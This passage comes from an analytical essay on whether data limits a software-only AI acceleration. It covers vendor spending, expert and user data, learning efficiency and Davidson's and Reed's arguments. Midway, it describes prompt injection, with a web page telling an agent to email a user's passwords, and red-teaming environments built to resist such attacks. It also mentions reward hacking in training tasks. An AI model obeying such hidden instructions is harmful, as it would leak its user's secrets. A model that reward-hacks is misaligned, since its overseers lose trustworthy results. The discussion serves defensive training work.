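Adding the latest annual rates for Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake, micro1 and Innodata gives a crude version of that estimate, just under $5 billion. The total leaves out Scale AI and the dozens of small companies that sell environments, includes some sales to customers other than AI laboratories, and combines figures from different months. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI alone will spend $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. Even twice the total for these five companies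 would be only about half of that.

The few figures for individual laboratories also suggest that they spend much less on data than on computing power. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Muppidi reports in *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show* that computing power makes up the vast majority of costs at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI projected that training its models and running them for customers would cost about $235 billion through 2028.

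Zhu and Kang seem to reach the opposite conclusion, estimating that the main data vendors' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the computing power used to train that year's leading models. However, they count only each model's final training run, and laboratories use far more computing power on experiments and unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs accounted for 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If that share applied to the other developers too, data would have cost about 0.31 times as much as research computing.

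Zhu and Kang also look at one model, MiniMax-M1, whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 items of data and $500,000 of computing power. If people had made every item at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million. But the $100 is an assumption. MiniMax hasn't published what it paid, and models may have produced some of the items for much less.

Buying a practice task and training on it can cost similar amounts. Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on one task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A laboratory that saves $500 by buying a cheaper task could therefore waste $2,400 if the task's scorer is broken. Mechanize has an interest in this argument because it sells expensive tasks, but the reasoning is sound if its estimate is roughly right.

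Data's small share of spending doesn't show that laboratories could do without it. Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard result from economics to researchers and computing power. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, and doubling every input would double its output, then an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 per cent more of that input. If this also held for data, and data took up a fifth of the budget, 1 per cent more data would raise output by about 0.2 per cent. But the result only describes small changes, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a laboratory had a hundred times as much research labour and no new data from outside.

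### Why laboratories outsource, and what they make themselves

Laboratories outsource mainly to save time. Copying a website takes a lot of routine programming, and their own engineers would have to drop other work to do it. A vendor such as Mercor can also find fifty tax accountants faster than a laboratory could hire them, and it already has people to check their work. One founder said the large vendors' advantage is the workers they already have.

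A vendor learns what its customers are trying to teach their models. Several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale AI after Meta invested in it, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were ordering. Security is also a concern. A breach at Mercor in March 2026 put its customers and contractors at risk, and Meta suspended its work with the company, though OpenAI and Anthropic continued theirs.

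Kourabi and Patel say laboratories buy in very different ways. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. This encourages competition and should bring prices down, but Anthropic has to manage all these suppliers. They think OpenAI buys from fewer vendors and spends more in total. It is also building its own team to recruit and manage experts, as xAI has done from the start. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams choose many of the environments.

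A laboratory that makes its own data avoids the vendor's margin, which was about a third of revenue at Mercor in the second quarter of 2026. It can also keep its plans secret. Another reason, according to Barber and Denain, is that laboratories already employ experts in some fields, including AI research. A software-only acceleration would depend most on AI research tasks. Laboratories probably need vendors least for these tasks, though their researchers can make them only at human speed.

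Some data comes from partnerships with other companies. Anthropic works with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms aren't public, but Barber and Denain think these companies probably often help make environments or tasks. A company like Salesforce knows far better than any vendor how people use its software and where they get stuck.

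### What laboratories learn from users

People who use AI products also produce training data, often without meaning to. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding tool to sort a list of customers by surname. The tool writes a function, and the programmer accepts it but changes one line so that it handles "van der Berg" correctly. The company behind the tool now has a realistic task, the model's attempt and an expert's correction, without paying for any of them.

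Kourabi and Patel argue that carefully selected data of this kind allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of AI coding tools, to train competitive models without a large lab's resources. Google could have even more of it, because hundreds of millions of people use its documents, spreadsheets and maps. As of January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics was a bigger obstacle than technology to training Gemini, Google's main AI model, on this data. Google has also made products such as Gmail harder to scrape, so vendors will find it harder to build accurate copies of them.

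Chatbot conversations show what people want, but they are a less reliable guide to whether an answer is correct. In the tax case, Anna would probably have been happy with the first answer, because she didn't know about the deadline either. An accountant would have caught the mistake. User data is therefore best where users are experts or can quickly see whether an answer works, as in programming.

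This data also depends on having users. If a laboratory kept its best models to itself during a software-only acceleration, only its own staff would generate data by using them, because the public would be using older models.

### Is expert data the bottleneck?

Besiroglu and colleagues claim that experts' knowledge, much of it never written down, is now the bottleneck to AI progress. They point out that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used more computing power in training than GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and translate languages because it had learned from text. This is good evidence that the choice of data matters, but it doesn't show that a laboratory in 2026 would gain more from adding experts than from adding chips.

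Mercor's chief executive also argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, in an article about his company's latest fundraising, PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Vendors have an obvious reason to make this claim.

Barber and Denain's interviews partly support this. Interviewees agreed that good tasks are scarce, and laboratories are paying for more of them. But the main difficulties they named were preventing reward hacking and keeping quality high while making more tasks. One founder said it is hard to manage experts and check their work, but not that hard to find them. A researcher at a newer AI developer, which buys this data, also named quality control and added that it is hard to know whether contractors are just getting a language model to do the work. If they are, the laboratory is paying expert wages for text it could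 have generated itself.

The progress of some models also suggests that post-training data is valuable. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so about 18 months of improvement came from post-training. They also believe that buying RL environments played a large part in the progress of two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But OpenAI also greatly increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning over those 18 months, so it's unclear how much of its improvement came from the training tasks.

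How much of this work AI systems could take over depends on which of these is the bottleneck. If experts' knowledge is scarce, AI systems can't replace it just by working faster. If the difficulty is mostly in checking tasks and closing loopholes, better AI systems could do more of the work. Some vendors already rely heavily on AI. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, apparently not counting what it pays contractors. Inc. Russia reports that micro1's margins are rising as it shifts towards data that models produce without human involvement, such as descriptions of videos.

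## The case that new data must come from outside the laboratory

Laboratories buy a lot of data today, but that doesn't show that they will always have to. The four main arguments that they will are that much skill was never written down, that practice needs real problems, that a model can't simulate what it doesn't understand, and that some data takes a long time to collect. All four would matter much less if models could learn from as little data as people do.

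### How much data a skill takes today

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, compares how much language people and AI models learn from. He estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as many as a person does by adulthood, and the "million fold" difference that Patel mentions would require 200 trillion.

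Models also need a lot of data for each new skill after pre-training. Patel says every skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. He cites vendors' job listings, including one for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, but gives no count. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts it hundreds or thousands of times. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if her previous 16 years of physical experience count as training.

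One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for humans. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold that much learned knowledge. He thinks evolution more likely found good rules for learning.

Another objection is that bigger models learn more from each token. This is true, but only up to a point. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a model's average next-token penalty roughly follows

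*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When a laboratory divides its computing power between *N* and *D* in the best way, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same penalty. The laboratory could then cut its data by a factor of

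1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. Either figure is tiny compared with 50,000, so size alone can't make today's models as efficient as people. A different learning method might, and that is the main reply from people who expect a fast acceleration.

Patel also explains that laboratories can tolerate this inefficiency because they train a model once and then run it in billions of sessions, so they can afford to spend enormous sums on teaching it common tasks. The expense is harder to justify for a skill that few people use, and laboratories can't buy demonstrations of a technique invented last week.

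### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Besiroglu and colleagues at Mechanize give the example of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's computer systems running. Current coding tools learned mainly from tasks with simple tests, so they can produce a setup that works when someone tries it. Besiroglu and colleagues say the job also involves preventing one failure from bringing down the whole system and keeping the settings on different machines from gradually diverging. An engineer might know which warnings matter because she was on duty the last time somebody ignored one, and she probably never wrote this down.

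The argument is that skilled work depends on this knowledge, that few people have it, and that models can get it only if those people put it into training tasks. If all of this is true, more computing power can't make up for a shortage of experts.

Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, says his company already has this problem. It builds RL environments for several frontier laboratories. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page that tells an AI agent to email its user's passwords to a stranger. Building good tasks takes red-teamers, people who are very skilled at finding such attacks, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also thinks recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current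 training methods to use directly. This could change, but for now he expects rushing the work would produce "slop".

Experts are probably not the only possible source of this knowledge, because they learned much of it by trial and error. A laboratory could let AI agents run a copy of a computer system for months, break parts of it and see what happens. It could also have one model attack another, with a program checking whether the second model revealed a password. Models could practise this way without human red-teamers, though the humans might still think of attacks that the models miss.

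A laboratory can't do this for nursing or plumbing, because it has no patients to treat or pipes to repair. AI research is much easier, since the laboratory already has the computers and many of the best experts. The shortage of experts could therefore delay AI systems from doing all of AI research and limit what they can do in other fields, but it doesn't show that a software-only acceleration is impossible. McIntyre, like Mechanize, sells the environments he says are hard to make, although that also gives him direct experience of the difficulty.

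### A supply of real problems

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of problems to practise on. His argument has five steps:

1. Getting good at most things takes practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning from less data doesn't help, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
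4. Simulations and synthetic data can't replace it.
5. For most work other than coding, then, the data will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

Reed points out that most of the web's text about work describes or comments on the work, and doesn't record anyone doing it. This is why the second step can hold even though the web has text about almost every kind of work. He compares training on this text to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games. For example, people have written plenty of strategy advice for the card game Dominion, and Reed says Claude can write compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it. Programming is the main exception, because the text in a code repository is the work itself.

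Reed asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, which is at least a year of full-time work for ten million people. He thinks most other tasks are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

The fourth step has two parts, the first of which is about measurement. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated laboratory could judge its models only by its own tests, and its models might get better at the tests without getting better at the work. Reed cites SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from real projects. The people who maintain those projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

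The second part would apply even to a perfect simulator. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model to run a restaurant. It can simulate the kitchen, but it can't look up whether people nearby would pay $18 for a new dish, because they won't decide until somebody offers it to them. Reed connects this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on how markets bring together knowledge that no single planner has.

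AI systems might instead invent a learning method so good that, once outside the data centre, they could learn any job as people do. Reed doubts that they could identify the best method without testing candidates on a varied set of real problems. However, a laboratory has many kinds of digital tasks, and nobody knows whether those are varied enough.

Even if every step of Reed's argument is right, AI systems could still become extremely good at AI research, because a data centre supplies real research problems. Researchers get a new problem to solve when a training method fails, and can measure how much computing power it saves when it works. Reed concludes that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in every field, though he says superintelligence is possible. If he is right, a software-only acceleration could still happen, but most of its benefits would at first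 be confined to software.

Tests can mislead AI researchers too, as Nathan Lambert discusses in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. AI agents can already run experiments to lower a model's prediction penalty, but users don't always find a model with a lower penalty more useful. A laboratory with no outside users could spend months improving the wrong thing, although its own researchers, human or artificial, could still notice whether a new model was better at their work. Lambert expects AI to keep contributing to its own improvement, but with enough friction that progress looks closer to linear than explosive.

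### Simulating what a model doesn't understand

Some sceptics point to what Transformer describes as a "catch-22" in simulation. They say models don't understand messy real settings well enough to create data that captures them, and won't until they have that data.

If a laboratory asks a model to simulate a hospital ward, the simulated patients might all describe their symptoms as clearly as a textbook does. A second model could learn to diagnose them perfectly and then fail with a real patient who forgets to mention a medicine. The laboratory wouldn't notice this weakness in advance, because the first model would also have written the test.

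*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, a hospital software company, found the tool accurate in internal tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors who had already spotted the illness. The tool had learned from real records, which suggests that even real data can be misleading if nobody tests the tool where people will use it.

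Narayanan and Kapoor's main comparison is between AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero played against itself, learned from the games, and then played better games. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, and that driving gave developers better data for improving the software. AlphaZero needed only hours, but the cars took more than two decades. They explain that developers couldn't safely make each round of driving much bigger than the last.

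Suppose a company needs to go from 1,000 miles of driving per round to 100 million, and each round takes six months. If it can drive ten times as far in each round as in the last, it needs five increases, or two and a half years. If it can only double the distance, it needs 17 increases, or eight and a half years.

The comparison supports the claim that learning from the real world is slow, but not the catch-22, because the developers found a way out. They started with a limited understanding of driving, collected some data, improved the software and used it to collect more. Even a rough simulation based on partial understanding can be useful if developers keep correcting it with real data. A laboratory would need some outside data to make those corrections, but a little would be enough.

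The cars' slow progress also had causes that apply less to AI research. A mistake on the road can kill someone, while a failed training experiment usually just wastes computing time. Computers and machine-learning methods improved greatly over those two decades, so the developers spent part of the time waiting for technology that AI companies already have. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss which AI agents work well, and Narayanan treats the harm errors cause as separate from the difficulty of collecting data. He thinks AI research tools are more useful than shopping agents partly because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase.

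Narayanan has since clarified that he mostly means the world outside the laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference, he says that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor, is achievable in a laboratory. But he expects unreliability, regulation and tacit knowledge to slow AI's effects on the economy. His group tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes whether a model succeeds every time it attempts the same task, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

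The self-driving comparison gives little reason to think a software-only acceleration is impossible, but it does suggest that AI would spread slowly in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, that models that learned from games and then did well at open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations.

### Waiting for the data

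Reed gave Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Suppose every employee wore a camera, talked through their work and answered an AI system's questions. Reed thinks that recording enough data to begin would take months, that the first round of training wouldn't work, and that developers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects these delays to stretch an AI takeoff by several years.

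The first round might fail if, for example, the cameras showed an engineer adjusting a machine but missed the reading on a screen to her left. The company would have to move the cameras and start again. Hiring more people to wear cameras wouldn't help, because nobody would know the reading was missing until a model had trained on the first recordings.

Davidson offers a partial solution in his essay for Forethought. He suggests recording 1,000 people in each job for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience per job and plenty of data on tasks that take a day or a week. But no four-month recording can capture a complete two-year project. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* applies this concern to AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. It argues that models would need data on projects lasting months, and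 that a shortage could delay this automation by years or even decades. The shortage is less severe in software, because some public repositories cover years of work.

Even a short wait matters if everything else gets much faster. Lambert uses a rule from computing called Amdahl's law to explain why adding more AI agents gives diminishing returns, and the same rule applies to waiting for data. If a share *s* of a project's time can't be shortened, and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

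1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. Suppose AI makes everything except data collection 100 times faster. If data collection takes 10 per cent of the original time, the project becomes only about nine times faster. If it takes 1 per cent, the project becomes about 50 times faster.

TSMC is an odd example for a software-only acceleration, though, because AI systems wouldn't need to know how to make chips until later. For Reed's argument to apply earlier, AI research itself would have to involve long waits for outside data. Researchers wait for long training runs, but that delay comes from limited computing power and would exist even with perfect data. Reed names other parts of the work that might take experience to learn, such as running very large computing clusters and coordinating dozens of research projects. A laboratory could record its own staff doing these things, although it might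 have to fix its recordings and try again.

Reed's estimate of "several years" rests on his guesses about how many rounds would fail and how long each would take. If he is right, an acceleration would be slower, and AI would take longer still to master factories. But the delay would end once the data arrived, so it can't make an acceleration impossible.

### Collecting data on a much larger scale

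Will Depue, an AI researcher, thinks data will determine how quickly AI automates the economy. In *A Stargate for Data*, he argues that today's training methods are good enough for most valuable work, provided computing power keeps growing and algorithms improve slightly. He thinks models would be as good at accounting as they are at programming if their training data covered both equally well.

Depue estimates that laboratories spend about $7 billion a year on outside data vendors and expects this to pass $100 billion by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year for four years. He argues that the last pieces of data can be the most valuable. If a model can do 99 per cent of a job, a person still has to do the rest, so a company might pay a great deal for the data that would let the model do all of it.

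Depue proposes collecting data as ambitiously as companies build data centres. The project would begin with a survey of what data exists and what is missing. Developers would predict what a model in 2030 would still be bad at and start collecting data on it now. They could buy companies for their records, persuade others to stop deleting theirs, or run businesses at a loss to learn from them. He also suggests laws covering data from government-funded research.

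This is a plan for automating the economy with current methods. Depue says a breakthrough such as recursive self-improvement would be welcome but isn't necessary, so his claim doesn't rule out a software-only acceleration. If such an acceleration produced models that needed much less data, laboratories might need to spend far less than $100 billion a year on it.

One reader of the essay objected that companies with valuable records will refuse to let laboratories keep them, and suggested models that learn on the job inside each company without sending anything back. That would reduce the need for a central collection, but what a model learned about handling claims at one insurer wouldn't be available to a model at another, so each company would have to wait for its own model to learn.

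## The case that AI systems could make the data or need less of it

Much of the case for outside data assumes that AI systems will go on needing far more data than people do. Tom Davidson, in the essay he published with Forethought in September 2026, argues that AI systems could fix this before they tried to learn everybody's job. He describes three stages:

1. Laboratories scale up current methods until AI systems match people at AI research.
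2. The AI systems improve AI software very quickly inside a data centre. Along the way they find a learning algorithm that needs about as little data as a person does, or less.
3. Laboratories collect a modest amount of real-world data for each job, and AI systems learn the jobs from it.

With today's methods, a laboratory that wanted to automate accounting, nursing and plumbing might need millions of trajectories for each. In Davidson's scenario, it first needs large amounts of data for only one occupation, AI research, which already takes place inside the laboratory. If its AI systems are bad at deciding when to abandon a failing experiment, it can look up the cases they got wrong, have them think at length about each one, and train them on the best answers. It can also let some of the experiments run to the end to find out which decisions were right.

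Davidson says the explosion starts when a laboratory would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He guesses that the two together would then do about ten times as much research work as the humans alone. If research work and computing power each account for half of software progress, ten times the work would make that progress about three times faster (10^0.5).

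He accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay this starting point. If skills learned in one RL environment carry over poorly to other tasks, laboratories may have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research. So Davidson and Reed disagree less about how hard it is to automate AI research than about what happens afterwards.

Davidson doesn't expect data quantity to be a problem during the explosion. Software progress lets a model reach the same performance with less computing power and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory couldn't train on ten times as many tokens each year even if it had them. It could also get more training signal from each practice task by scoring the intermediate steps, since a model may now take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a single score.

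A related worry is that some improvements help only in large training runs, so AI systems might stop finding them once computing power stops growing. Davidson classes this as a shortage of computing power. In September he thought it could plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion, but he now thinks the effect is probably small (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). He bases this on a guess about how often AI companies measure their progress.

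### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Sceptics often point out that AI models do badly on tasks unlike those in their training. Davidson agrees that this is true of trained networks, but says it is much less true of learning algorithms, the procedures that set a network's parameters during training. A network trained to find tumours in X-rays can't translate French, but a laboratory can use much the same procedure to train another network on French text.

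Davidson's examples include AlphaZero, which used one algorithm to learn several board games, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers developed the Transformer for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control. He also points to people, whose brains evolved only for life on the savanna but who can learn string theory.

A laboratory could check for this kind of transfer, which evolution never did. It might develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then test it on the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. Davidson thinks an algorithm that learned all of these quickly would probably learn physical jobs quickly too.

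The examples show that a learning algorithm can be general, but the third stage needs one that is also efficient. The Transformer worked for images, but it was trained on a great many of them. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compares ordinary deep learning with "meta-learning", in which researchers train a network to be a fast learner. It describes the ordinary methods as general but inefficient, and the fast learners as efficient but limited to one domain. The systems it studied were small and are now old, and people are both general and efficient, so nothing rules out an AI system that is both. But most of the AI algorithms that have transferred well to new domains were inefficient.

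This is a particular problem for one of Davidson's most promising routes, in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given without any change to its parameters. For example, someone can paste in the rules of a new card game and the model can start to play. Davidson expects this ability to improve enormously if models can store what they learn as internal "thoughts" instead of words. The learning algorithm would then be part of the trained network, and he says trained networks transfer badly. He acknowledges that this is an in-between case. A laboratory would have to test whether the learning ability itself carried over to new kinds of work.

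He names three other routes. Laboratories could improve the algorithms that train models from scratch, though he is unsure that this alone would match people. They could have AI systems expand a little real data into a lot of synthetic data. Or they could have many automated researchers search in parallel for an entirely new approach. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that some human researchers have already left frontier companies to look for one. Reed told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be worse at finding new paradigms.

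### No better examples to copy

Today a laboratory can often improve its data by getting it from more skilled people. It can replace students' solutions with professors', or hire former bankers to build financial models, as OpenAI did. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that a laboratory could easily get from human experts or from things they have built, such as complex software. Hiring more skilled people could not raise quality above this ceiling, so AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen.

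A model could produce training data better than its usual output by thinking for much longer. For example, it might spend ten hours and fifty failed attempts on the design of an experiment. The laboratory would then train the next model to propose the successful design in a few minutes, and give that model ten hours to improve on it. Laboratories could also set problems that nobody can solve but whose answers a computer can check. A program can easily time a new sorting method, for instance, even if no programmer could have invented it. Human experts already build some RL environments around tasks that they couldn't do themselves, so the quality of training data isn't limited by the ability of the people who make it.

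It would take more effort, though, and use computing power that the laboratory needs for experiments. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including Davidson's own, extrapolate past progress in software. If much of that progress came from copying better and better human work, the forecasts overestimate the speed of progress after the copying stops.

Davidson thinks the effect may be small, because data in many areas is already close to the ceiling and software progress in those areas has plausibly not slowed. But this is weak evidence about what happens above the ceiling, because labs can still ask an expert when they get stuck.

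### No textbooks for new methods

AI systems would also lose the help of what people have written about AI research if they invented a replacement for the Transformer. Today's models know a lot about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs, but nothing similar would exist for a replacement invented last week. Davidson calls the resulting loss of skill the "paradigm tax".

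For example, a model may recognise a common mistake in training a Transformer because hundreds of people have complained about it online. If a new architecture replaced the Transformer, the model would have only one technical report to learn from. AI systems that had caught up with human researchers on the old methods could then fall behind again on the new ones. New programming languages and new ways of organising research would cause the same problem.

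The AI systems could write up their invention and add the report to the training data, but Davidson says this would help less than one might think, because a model that needs thousands of examples of an idea won't understand it well from a few papers. The AI systems would have to use the new method in many settings and write up the results, which takes time and computing power. Or they could look for ways to train models on fewer examples. Laboratories might also avoid some promising inventions because teaching them to models would take too many resources.

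People also have to learn new methods, and nobody has much experience with a technique that has just been invented. Davidson expects AI systems to eventually become better than people at learning new methods, because thousands of copies can practise at the same time. The difficulty is at the start, when AI systems still learn inefficiently.

One reader of the essay on Forethought's newsletter suggested that an explosion may be difficult or impossible before AI learns about as efficiently as people. Research taste goes out of date as a field moves, so researchers have to keep acquiring it from a few recent results. If AI systems can't learn from so few examples, they might never find the efficient learning algorithm that would let them do so. Patel asks much the same question in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and leaves it for a later essay.

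Davidson answers that human researchers would keep doing the parts of the work that have little data. If they weren't available, the AI systems could get by with constant checking and very long thinking. This seems plausible for the early stages, but any work left to humans would still move at human speed.

### Whether a handicap stops acceleration

Davidson would be surprised if both obstacles together made the explosion take more than twice as long. He also argues that they wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one month to get from there to superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second would still be much quicker.

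A longer series shows what this depends on. If each step doubles the research the AI systems can do, but the next step needs a third more research, each step takes (4/3) ÷ 2 = 2/3 as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 8 and 5.3. The table shows how different handicaps affect this made-up series, in months.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
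| None | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Constant: every step takes half as long again | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Growing by a fifth at each step | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Growing by half at each step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Davidson is right that a constant handicap doesn't stop acceleration. A handicap that grows by half at each step does stop it. In general, if each step would take a fraction *q* of the time of the last, and the handicap grows by a factor *g* at each step, progress accelerates only if

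*q* × *g* < 1.

In Davidson's example *q* is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple at each step to cancel the acceleration. If *q* were 0.95, the handicap would only have to grow by about 5 per cent per step. His argument is therefore strongest if the explosion would have been very fast without the handicap.

Some people doubt that the steps would get shorter at all. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives a calculation in which limited computing power makes the returns to research too low for an explosion. If the doubters are right, even a constant handicap would make slow progress slower, but data isn't the main reason there would be no explosion.

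It is harder to say whether the handicap would grow. The paradigm tax probably would at first. The first new method might be a variation on the Transformer, so most of the old tutorials would still help, but the fifth might have almost nothing in common with it. The tax would stop growing once the old writing was no help at all.

With such a limit, the handicap might grow by half at each of three steps and then stay the same. The steps would then take 12, 12, 12, 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and so on. If the series continued forever, it would add up to 72 months, compared with 36 without a handicap. The acceleration would start three years late, and the total time would double, which is the most that Davidson expects.

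The tax could also shrink. In part of his essay, Davidson describes it as a one-time delay that would end once laboratories developed AI systems that can master new ideas without a large body of writing.

The computing power needed to make data above the human-quality ceiling has no such obvious limit. As models improve, they need harder practice tasks, which may take days instead of minutes to attempt. Transformer reported some guesses that data generation uses around 20 per cent of computing power. If that share grew by half at each step, it would reach 30, 45 and 68 per cent, and after four steps data generation would need more chips than the laboratory had. But better software would reduce the computing power needed to produce data, so the share would grow like this only if the tasks got harder faster than the software improved.

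In AI research, the handicap seems more likely to grow for a while and then level off than to keep growing. Researchers can measure whether a new training method works even if no person understands it, so much of the checking doesn't get harder as AI systems overtake people. But the handicap could keep growing for much longer if the remaining steps depended mostly on decisions that take a year to prove right or wrong. Nobody has published measurements that would show which is true.

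### How much children learn from

People learn from little data, which shows that efficient learning is possible. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 10 million to 100 million words by adolescence. Davidson thinks language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person reads.

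These comparisons are very rough, because a child also sees the things people are talking about and can ask questions. Patel estimates that a person's senses take in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would remove much of the gap. But he points out that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else despite missing much of this information, so sensory data probably doesn't explain why people learn so well.

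Another objection is that people learn new skills quickly only because they already know so much. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this point about teenagers learning to drive. If so, it is fairer to compare people with models that have already had broad training. Such models learn some things from a few examples in context, but they still need many examples from experts for each new professional skill.

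Researchers can also test the gap by giving a model only as much language as a child gets. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has asked them to train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that about 56 per cent of the organisers' text was transcribed or scripted speech. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences, such as "the keys to the house are here" and "the keys to the house is here", and check which one the model assigns a higher probability.

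Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared several of these models and found that they generally fell short of people at grammar. The comparison favours the models, because they usually train on the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each conversation once. Training on text that resembled what children hear gave no consistent advantage, so the gap doesn't seem to come simply from using the wrong material.

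Frank found a possible clue in how vocabulary grows. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to

(age)^*κ*.

If *κ* is 1, a child's odds of saying a given word double when her age doubles. Frank's estimates of *κ* ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 the same doubling in age raises the odds about 1,550-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

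He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. The estimates of *κ* for these models were close to 1, so the models didn't get better at learning words as they learned more of them. Children may speed up because their brains mature, or because the language they know helps them understand new words. Parents' reports also partly measure how well children can speak. The study suggests that an efficient algorithm would have to get better at learning as it learned, but it doesn't show how to build one.

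### Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Recent experiments have made language models learn noticeably more from the same text by spending more computing power on it. The obvious method is to train a bigger model for more passes over the text, but the model eventually memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how to avoid this, using only 200 million tokens of web text in most experiments.

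Kim and colleagues first used much stronger "weight decay", which pulls all the parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best setting for large models was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately, starting from different random parameters, and averaged their predictions. The models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that unlimited computing power would raise this to 5.17 times.

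Running several models for every answer is expensive. A single new model, trained on the original text and on text written by a group of eight models, avoided most of that cost. It was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

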